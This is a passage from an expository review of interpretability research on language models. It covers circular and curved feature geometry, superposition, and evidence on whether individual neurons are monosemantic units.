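The model seems to represent uncertainty about which day it is by distance from the centre of the circle, rather than by a position between two days. When Gupta and colleagues varied the wording from "always on Monday" to an even split between two days, the vectors moved towards the centre but stayed close to one day's ray. At the even split, the radius was 21–27% smaller. Olah's scaling condition predicts this if intensity represents confidence.

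Vectors from ordinary web text didn't fill the gaps either. They formed seven clusters after the researchers subtracted the part that the preceding words contribute equally to every weekday.

If Gupta and colleagues are right, seven one-dimensional features can describe the days after all. The overlap of 0.62 does little harm when a token names only one day. On "Monday", the reading along Tuesday's direction would be 0.62, and a neuron with a threshold of 0.8 would not respond to it. But weekdays are an easy case for this view because there are only seven of them. The researchers did not test a quantity that varies smoothly, such as color.

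*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B does calendar arithmetic by adding numbers rather than by moving around the circle. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 into February. This differs from the account of Engels and colleagues, who had described the circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks.

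The two inputs meet in layer 18, at the last token of the question, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer there until layers 22 to 25. They used distributed alignment search to find the subspaces that held the result. Copying this part of the activation vector from the sum "6 + 8 =" into a question about months usually made the model answer "February". Copying it from the question about August into a sum made the model answer 14. Even when the model got a question about months wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied part produced the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of cases.

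The addition does involve circles, but they represent numbers. The model records where the total falls in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For example, a total of 14 is at position 4 in the cycle of 10 and position 0 in the cycle of 2. The model uses the same cycles for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, but their result fits the earlier patching by Engels and colleagues, who changed the day or month on its own token, before any addition. The circle there identifies the month, and later layers depend on it, so the readout claim holds for that plane. This doesn't show that the model gets its answer by rotating the circle.

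### How correlated words make circles

If the model doesn't rotate the circle of months, something else must explain why the months are in order. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the order can come from which words occur together. Features in Elhage and colleagues' toy model were mostly independent. They had seen correlated features distort the geometry, and sometimes merge into one, but had no general theory of this effect.

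Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on passages from Wikipedia. Each of 10,000 common words was a feature with the value 1 if it appeared in the passage and 0 otherwise, and the network had to compress these values into fewer dimensions, such as 1,000. Each month was therefore a one-dimensional feature. January appears with December and February more often than with August, and the directions the network learned for the months formed a circle in calendar order.

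Overlap between related words can help the network, although the standard account treats interference as an error that the network has to suppress. When "December" is present, "Christmas" is more likely to be present too, so a little of December's signal leaking into the reading for "Christmas" improves the network's guess. The effect can be large. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word present, but in 81% of the passages that contained it, the other words improved the reconstruction.

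Weight decay also favors overlapping directions for related words, because they keep the weights small. If each of 10,000 words has a direction of about length one, the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. Storing only the shared structure of the data in 1,000 dimensions reduces that total to about 1,000.

In a smaller test with 12 features whose correlations ran in a cycle, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and in opposite pairs when it had six to ten. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own dimension. So the circle in this experiment is a product of superposition, although not the kind in which features are nearly orthogonal.

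Prieto and colleagues do not think this explains every circle. Networks that learn to add numbers in a cycle, as on a clock face, form circles even when no two numbers occur together more often than any other two. The researchers also studied a network trained to output the direction of one US city from another, such as north-west. It learned a map, and probes could recover the coordinates of cities they had not been fitted to. Keeping only the two coordinates from each city's vector lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only the coordinates lowered it to 22%.

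In the first kind, each point stands for something that is present or absent, and the shape comes from the data. In the second, the network stores a quantity such as a longitude, and the shape is a plot of the quantities it needs. A circle of months that reflects which months occur together is probably of the first kind. On current evidence, the first kind is also the better guess for the weekdays in language models.

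### A curve for counting characters

The best evidence for a feature that needs several dimensions comes from predicting line breaks, a task that involves a real quantity. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. To predict a break, a model needs the number of characters already in the line, the line width, and the length of the next word, but its input is a list of tokens with no character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

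When the researchers averaged the activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe still predicted the count almost perfectly, explaining 98.5% of the variance, so a probe's success does not by itself show that a feature has a single direction.

A dictionary of 10 million latents split this curve among ten latents, each of which responded to a limited range of character counts. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. Two or three were active at a time, and mixing them in different proportions reproduced the stretch of curve between them. Together, the ten latents closely reconstructed all 150 averages, with slight kinks in the reconstructed curve near the latents' directions.

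The model depends on this subspace. Removing it greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. In one prompt, the researchers replaced the average vector for the true count, 42, with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they edited only the six dimensions.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that one dimension would not be enough, partly because it would limit resolution. If 150 counts lay at equal distances along a single ray, the last vector would have to be 150 times as long as the first. On a curve, all the vectors can have similar lengths and still be far enough apart to distinguish.

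The second reason is that the model has to compare two counts, the current count a and the line width b. An attention head computes where to attend using dot products. If a and b are angles on a circle, their dot product is cos(a − b), which is largest when they are equal. If the head first rotates one of them by an angle φ, the dot product is largest when the count is φ short of the width, so the head can detect the end of a line of any width. If a and b were numbers along one direction, their dot product would be proportional to ab, which grows with both instead of peaking when they match.

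The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but the researchers found heads that perform this rotation. Before the rotation, the directions for count and width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Inside one head, it was close to 1 when the count was slightly below the width. One head alone would have confused 5 remaining characters with 17, but several heads used different offsets, which together gave a finer estimate than any one could.

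Here the model computes with the shape itself, which was missing in the case of the months. This contradicts the view that features are one-dimensional but poses little problem for the reconstruction claim. The organization claim is harder to judge. Gurnee and colleagues say that the ten latents and the curve are two descriptions of the same thing, and they found similar latents in dictionaries of different sizes. They also say that the latents carry a "complexity tax", because they turn one rotation into many connections between latents. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reaches a similar view and compares single latents to blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant.

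A later test, described in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), calls for some caution. Researchers fitted a helix to the character count at one layer of a model and removed it. Line breaking hardly got worse at ordinary line widths and declined noticeably only on wider lines. The helix had three dimensions and fitted the counts imperfectly, so what remained may have been enough for the model to break lines. The model may also have recovered the count from elsewhere.

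### Storing a sequence by size

Olah wrote that if representations turned out not to be linear in his sense, it would be "back to the drawing board". A month later, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) presented such a case in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a single activation vector, to repeat a sequence of up to nine random symbols drawn from a set of 30. Once the network has read the sequence, the vector has to hold all of it.

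The researchers tested whether each position in the sequence has its own subspace by swapping the contents of one subspace and checking whether only that symbol changed in the output. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. Both kinds of swap worked in large networks but failed in the smallest ones. In the smallest networks, the symbols seemed to share the same directions at every position, with the position determining how large each contribution was.

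Suppose the sequence is B, D, A. The network might store it as

h = **b** + 0.1**d** + 0.01**a**

where the bold letters are the directions for the symbols. The largest part is **b**, so the network outputs B. It then receives B as its next input and subtracts **b**, which leaves **d** as the largest part, and so on. The researchers called this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. The table shows how often each kind of swap produced the intended sequence:

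| Network size (entries in the vector) | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Size for each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The values in the last column are high even for large networks, which do have separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that their swap was flexible enough to imitate those subspaces too, so only the small networks are evidence for onions. Probes support the result in small networks. In those with 64 entries, a probe designed to read the whole sequence at once failed, while probes that removed one symbol at a time succeeded.

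The onion representation meets Olah's first condition, since the contributions add up, but not the second. Shrinking **d** to a tenth of its length represents D in a later position rather than a fainter D. If D came both second and third, the vector would contain 0.11**d**, and no direction would separate the two occurrences.

The result is also surprising for the superposition hypothesis. With 30 symbols and nine positions, there are 270 features to store, far more than the 48 dimensions, and no more than nine are active at once. One would expect overlapping directions under these conditions, but the smallest networks used only about 30 directions.

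So the broader definition does rule out some representations, and at least one kind of trained network uses one of them. This refutes the strong version, in which all features are linear, as a claim about neural networks in general, but it is only weak evidence against the claim for language models. An onion representation only works for information that the network needs in a fixed order, and Csordás and colleagues did not look for one in a transformer. They point out that language models also have many features and limited room for them, but the larger networks in their study used ordinary subspaces.

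The broader definition is too permissive in another respect. Engels and colleagues require "low-dimensional" features but do not say how low. A six-dimensional curve seems reasonable in a model with thousands of dimensions, but a theory that allowed a 500-dimensional feature could accommodate almost anything. Researchers would have to set the limit before they looked for features, as with the size of a dictionary. Irreducibility is also a matter of degree in practice, because real data never meet the strict definition exactly.

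### Why the order matters

In Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Jake Mendel drew a different lesson from the circle of weekdays. He was interested in the order of the days, rather than their similar directions or shared plane. The superposition hypothesis predicts that directions should overlap little, but not which features should be next to each other.

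The superposition hypothesis does not predict that a dictionary's directions for the days of the week will be arranged in order. Swapping the directions for Tuesday and Friday throughout the dictionary would put the days out of order, but the new dictionary would have the same number of directions and the same set of overlaps, and it could describe an equally sparse set of activation vectors.

Mendel argued that this leaves interpretability without an explanation of the table of numbers that lists where each direction points. Giving someone that table explains no more than giving them the network's weights. He thought the arrangement of the directions was very likely important for computation, and that understanding it might take a collection of separate explanations, some additional concepts, or a new theory.

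Later work supports him in part. Word statistics can produce the order of the months, and Llama 3.1 8B seems not to use that order for arithmetic. But the order is essential for the character count. If the 150 points along the curve were shuffled, no single rotation would line up each count with a slightly larger line width, so the heads that detect the end of a line would stop working.

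## Are single neurons already the network's units?

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for understanding a network. By late 2026, several groups had evidence that it often is in recent language models. Most neurons seem to have one main function, and a model depends mainly on their strongest activations. This counts against the capacity explanation, which holds that neurons are polysemantic because features outnumber the available dimensions. But even if every neuron had only one function, there would still be superposition, because hundreds of thousands of neurons write into a residual stream with a few thousand dimensions.

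### Mixed neurons in a network with room to spare

A neuron can respond to unrelated things even when every feature could have a neuron of its own. The simplest case is the earlier example of two features rotated 45 degrees away from the neurons' axes. If the features are "French" and "dogs", the two neurons are:

A = 0.71 × French + 0.71 × dogs

B = 0.71 × French − 0.71 × dogs

The sum 0.71A + 0.71B gives exactly the value of "French", and 0.71A − 0.71B gives exactly the value of "dogs". A researcher can undo this kind of mixing with a rotation, but couldn't if there were more features than dimensions.

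A nonlinear layer acts on each neuron separately, so the rotation can cause errors. With ReLUs, for example, B can't go below zero. Later weights can still read "French" as 1.41B and "dogs" as 1.41(A − B), which is correct whenever at most one of the features is present. When both are present, A is 1.41 and B is 0, so these formulas give 0 for "French" and 2 for "dogs" instead of 1 for each. If each feature independently appears on 1% of inputs, both appear together on only one input in 10,000. Training therefore puts little pressure on sparse features to line up with the neurons.

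Some calculations also need neurons that look mixed. A layer can multiply two numbers with the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, which for 3 and 5 gives 16 − 1 = 15. Neurons that approximate the square of x + y are active when either number is large, and someone who varied one number at a time would call them polysemantic. Memorization could produce mixed neurons without any features. Ten neurons that are each on or off have 1,024 possible patterns, enough to give each of 1,024 memorized items its own. Each neuron would then be on for 512 items that may have nothing in common. Theorists have designed networks that memorize this way, but the designs often need weights more precise than training is likely to produce.

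Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that this can happen even when there are more than enough neurons for all the features, because random starting weights can assign two features to the same neuron and training then strengthens both. Suppose each of 100 features ends up on whichever of 1,000 neurons was most sensitive to it at the start. Each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on the same neuron, so about five pairs will share one, even though some 900 neurons remain empty. The 16-neuron logic network, whose features shared neurons without needing to, may be a similar case.

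Doubling the number of neurons in this example would halve the number of shared pairs. Finding cleaner neurons in a larger network therefore doesn't confirm the capacity explanation, because accidental sharing also becomes rarer. A more telling experiment would keep the number of neurons the same and change something else.

### Early and middle layers

For years, some of the best evidence of superposition among a language model's neurons came from sparse probes, which are linear classifiers limited to a few neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained sparse probes to detect over 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The properties included the language of a text, parts of speech, and facts about people. If a probe succeeds with one neuron, that neuron may be dedicated to the property, but if the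 probe needs several, the property may be spread across them.

In early layers, many neurons responded to large collections of unrelated phrases. No single neuron picked out the phrase "social security", but a combination of a few polysemantic neurons did. In the middle layers, some properties, such as whether a text is Python code, seemed to have dedicated neurons. In toy models, networks that store features in superposition tend to have large weights and negative biases, which suppress weak interference. Going by this pattern, the first quarter of the nonlinear layers used much more superposition than the rest.

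Gurnee and colleagues wrote that they could not draw firm conclusions about neurons with a single meaning in the middle layers. Their evidence about the early layers is also limited. A probe shows that a researcher can identify "social security" from a group of neurons, but not that later layers use the group as a unit. The argument from weights assumes that toy models are a good guide. The study does show convincingly that many early neurons respond to unrelated phrases, which any view of neurons as natural units has to account for.

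Larger models represented properties with fewer neurons on average. Some properties gained a dedicated neuron, others split into finer properties, and many didn't change. This is roughly what one would expect if the number of available neurons affects how a model represents properties, but it is also consistent with chance playing a role.

### Tracing circuits through neurons

SAEs became popular partly because circuits made of latents seemed far smaller than circuits made of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that this was largely a result of how researchers had made the comparison. (This is Aryaman Arora of the research organization Transluce, not the Arora who studied word senses.)

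Each MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B computes 14,336 neuron activations, which a matrix then combines into the 4,096 outputs that the layer adds to the residual stream. Earlier work compared SAE latents with these outputs instead of with the neurons. No nonlinearity acts on the outputs individually, so there is little reason to expect each one to be meaningful.

The researchers repeated the comparison on subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They estimated how much each unit contributed to this preference and kept the largest contributors as the circuit. To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and checked that the preference remained. They also set the units in the circuit to their average values and checked that the preference disappeared.

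Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of layer outputs, but at first still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE latents. A better way of estimating contributions, which approximates each nonlinear step by a linear one for the given input, closed the gap between neurons and latents. With it, about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. Neurons also leave nothing out, whereas an SAE has an error term that may affect the output.

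The neurons in a small circuit may still each have more than one meaning. Every test sentence follows one of four simple templates, so a neuron that tracks plural subjects in these sentences could respond to something unrelated in a recipe. The result is better evidence that SAEs are unnecessary than that each neuron has only one meaning.

Arora and colleagues also studied how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Anthropic had traced a similar question in another model, using a replacement model built from learned features. With the new method, Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons for the Dallas question. They sorted 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different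 state. Changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer.

On most of 50 such questions, scaling the activation of one neuron in layer 23 by a factor between zero and two switched the model's answer from the capital to the state. This is a much smaller intervention than holding an SAE latent at ten times its maximum activation.

But the labels fit only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The 23 neurons were also chosen from 257 because they have meaningful descriptions, which makes the circuit look tidier than it is. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In the agreement task, they needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to preserve over 80% of the model's preference.

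### The cat, the car and the dogs

The two best-known examples in favour of the hypothesis come from the image classifier InceptionV1. One is a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The other is a circuit in which a clean car feature spreads into neurons that mostly detect dogs. Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019. He called both examples errors in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026).

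Cammarata writes that nothing in the network uses the combination of dog neurons that supposedly represents the car. If later layers had to recover the car from these neurons, some of their weights should have picked out that combination. Without such weights, the circuit shows ordinary reuse of dog neurons for a loosely related purpose. He also says this was the only such circuit he saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second.

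He now thinks that the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape shared by both, according to an *MIT Technology Review* report summarized by *Media Monitor* (2026). In 2020, Olah and colleagues had looked for a shared property and concluded that the neuron detected whiskers and shiny car fronts separately. The two accounts may be compatible, since a shared shape could explain how the neuron came to respond to both, even if training later added details specific to each.

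Cammarata's experiments with retrained networks are stronger evidence than either reinterpretation. Almost no neuron in InceptionV1's last layer was easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the model's size and training data the same but retrained it with architectural improvements that researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He found 99–100% of the neurons in the new last layer easy to interpret, so a shortage of neurons can't fully explain why the original neurons were so hard to interpret.

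Cammarata also trained versions that varied in size by a factor of 300. He reports that neurons in the small versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars where a large one has several for different kinds of car. The capacity explanation predicts instead that the small versions would combine unrelated features.

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues also drops less important features instead of combining them, unless the features are sparse. Perhaps the features of an image classifier aren't sparse enough, or the finer distinctions aren't important enough, for the network to benefit from making features share neurons. A language model has to represent far more rare things, so a result from InceptionV1 doesn't show whether its features share neurons. Also, "easy to interpret" is Cammarata's own judgment, in an essay that he presents as a working hypothesis.

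His alternative explanation for mixed neurons, which he calls recursive generalization, is that a neuron comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would find the combination arbitrary.

It is easy to invent a chain of associations between almost any two things, so the way to test the explanation is to check whether the stages appear in the right order during training. Cammarata says they do wherever he has looked. Even if the explanation is right about why two things share a neuron, later layers still receive the same signal from that neuron for "iy" and for "do it yourself" and must use other neurons to tell them apart.

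### Ninety percent of what?

Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, and he counts the two separately. Activations in Qwen and Llama can take either sign because each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one through a smooth version of the ReLU, and multiplies the results.

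This choice matters because a neuron that responds positively to the Titanic and negatively to something unrelated would count as two clean poles, even though its two features would form an antipodal pair like those in the toy model. A layer in which every pole represented exactly one feature could therefore still have twice as many features as neurons. The estimate rules out many unrelated features at each pole, but not this minimal form of superposition.

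The estimate also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata's Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range of activation strengths, and their median neuron scored 0 for interpretability. Part of the contrast between 2023 and 2026 therefore comes from looking at different activations, although the models and tools had also changed. Cammarata says that some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated responses occurred when the word "boat" was about to appear, a connection his tool missed because it looked only at earlier text.

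Focusing on strong activations is justified if the weak ones hardly affect the model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and routes each token to only a few of those groups. In each layer, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

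They then asked what the strong activations do. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output, and grouped similar cases into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some did not. The researchers describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

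AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, a language model that read only the description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text rarely mentions anything as specific as Colorado. SAE latents from untrained networks have also done well on similar tests.

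In another test, which is harder to pass by luck, the researchers removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions. They then replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones that a language model had guessed from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable, which a description that only sounded plausible shouldn't be able to do.

None of this rules out neurons working in groups. In the 50-neuron network that learned to compute 100 functions, each input strongly activated only five to seven neurons. Keeping the strongest 14% of activations would preserve most of what that network does, even though all of its neurons are shared. Activations can therefore be sparse whether or not neurons are shared, and the finding that most neurons have a single mode is better evidence against sharing.

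### More neurons in larger models

The figure of 320 out of 4,096 comes from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Instead of fixing the number of neurons, the team fixed the damage at the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model had to keep. The results for the four families of dense models, which have no experts, were:

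| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, with the share falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the number of neurons needed still rose because the larger models had so many more. Dense models also looked considerably less sparse than experts, for which Tigges and colleagues had reported 7.8%.

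One reason is that Tigges and colleagues neither altered nor counted the shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token. inneratom-ai found that the same team's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same loss.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron that responds to any word about food would look like a cheese neuron if the router sent its expert only words about cheese. In two mixture-of-experts models, the team sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The team had not yet tried this on the model that Goodfire studied, in which the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

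These findings show that an explanation of a single token may have to include 100,000 neurons or more. They don't show that any of these neurons has more than one function, and a large model could need more neurons because it uses more information. The post's title is therefore too strong if "clean" means that each neuron has only one function. The team was planning a separate study of Cammarata's 90% estimate.

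### Does a label explain anything?

Several researchers thought Cammarata had claimed too much. According to *Media Monitor*, *MIT Technology Review* reported that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Nanda also thought the work stretched the word "readable" too far.

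Potts's description was fairer in October than a month later, when Goodfire's technical paper supplied experiments. Hilton's point still holds despite the new evidence. If every neuron had a correct label, we would know what each one responds to, but still not how a hundred thousand of them together produce an answer. Smith had pointed out the same gap in catalogs of SAE latents. But this is a gap in human understanding, and it would be just as wide whether or not neurons were in superposition.

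Cammarata accepted that some people had taken his claims too far, and said it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. His view and the computation claim also differ on that question. Labeling individual neurons can't rule out that a layer computes extra features with overlapping combinations of neurons.

### What a neuron adds

Most of these studies begin with the text that activates a neuron. A neuron's output is simpler to study because the neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses these outputs to reconsider whether neurons are polysemantic.

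One neuron in layer 28 of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have almost nothing in common, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

This kind of sharing causes no interference, because the same output answers both questions. It also shows how a model could store more facts than it has neurons. The neuron computes several features if we count each fact about a John separately, but only one if we count the features that later layers can use, since those layers receive only "John".

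Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, which relates directions in the middle layers to the words the model is likely to produce. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

The low figure is direct evidence that language models mostly don't compute with shared neurons, even though sparse features are rarely active at the same time. A neuron has only one output vector. If it helped to compute two unrelated features with different outputs, the vector would have to contain a part for each, and the neuron would add both parts whenever either feature was active. Other neurons in each group would then have to outweigh the unwanted part, as they do in the networks that compute with shared neurons.

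In the 50-neuron network, each neuron took part in 10 to 12 functions, and its output vector mixed all of them. A lens applied to such a vector in a language model might give output too faint and mixed to read, instead of two clear concepts. Neurons with no readable output therefore deserve as much attention as neurons that show two concepts. The lens also relies on an average that is corrupted by noise from some positions in the text, as researchers at Anthropic reported in October 2026. They introduced a version that filters out much of the noise.

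Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off to see how the model recalls facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So a fact can be spread over many neurons without being hidden among unrelated ones. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen by their outputs and the texts that activate them steered models about as well as trained methods did, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

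### Half a million directions

Suppose every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has exactly one function, as the neuron view holds. The model has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 neurons. Each neuron writes along its own fixed direction in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so there are 112 write directions per dimension.

The stream has 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 write directions can be at right angles to one another. Even a single layer has 3.5 times that many neurons. The bound on squared overlaps that explained the pentagon implies that the typical overlap among all the write directions is at least 0.016, about what random directions would have.

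Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. When they moved outputs to other layers, the outputs still worked in much the same way. This supports the view that single neurons are already the network's units. It also justifies counting directions written in different layers together, which one could otherwise object to because a later layer might use the stream differently.

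Overlap alone isn't enough for superposition, however. If 112 neurons wrote along each of 4,096 perpendicular directions, the stream would contain no more features than dimensions. Some neurons surely do write similar things, as those involved in one fact seem to. But it is hard to believe that neurons as specific as "Titanic" and "Colorado" reduce to 4,096 unrelated outputs, and a language model's output layer reads tens of thousands of token directions from the same stream. Evidence that neurons are clean and specific therefore strengthens the case for superposition in the stream.

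Later neurons therefore face interference. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model needed about 105,000 neurons per token in the replication, so 100,000 is a reasonable guess for Llama. If that many neurons each added 1 along a random direction, reading along one neuron's direction would pick up a signal of 1 and interference of about √(100,000/4,096), or 5. This is only a rough estimate, because real activations differ greatly in strength and real directions aren't random. It suggests that later layers can't read most neurons individually. They probably respond to a few very strong neurons and to groups that add similar vectors, as happens when a model recalls a fact.

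The main thesis of *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) is that we should expect something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model without spare capacity, but not among its neurons. Linsefors argues that the stream has more need for compression, and that using superposition in both places would cause too much interference. A network could correct the resulting errors, but Linsefors doubts that this would be worthwhile.

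Linsefors also points out that parameter decomposition found fewer active parts in the nonlinear layers of a small language model than those layers have neurons. If the parts are real, the model doesn't have to share neurons among features. But two runs of the method did not find the same parts, so the number of parts is only moderately good evidence.

The neuron view thus contradicts the capacity explanation and, for most neurons, the computation claim. It is compatible with the reconstruction and readout claims for the residual stream, and may even depend on them, because neurons with separate functions have to communicate through overlapping directions. The early layers of Pythia remain the most likely place for unrelated features to share neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest that the switch to gated layers, which multiply two sums and are used in Llama and Qwen, may have let models represent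 more features without making their activations less sparse. Pythia's layers are the older type, so the 2023 and 2026 results could both be right for the models tested.

The neurons could also serve, instead of a learned dictionary, as the set of directions that the organization claim requires. One advantage is that they don't change when someone retrains an SAE. Together they also reproduce the nonlinear layers exactly, but this is true of any network's neurons, however mixed they are, so it isn't evidence that they are the right units. On subject–verb agreement, neurons and SAE latents gave equally small and accurate circuits, which counts against the view that only one set of directions can do so. Attention layers have no neurons of this kind. They read the residual stream along their own directions, which even a complete list of neuron labels would not explain.
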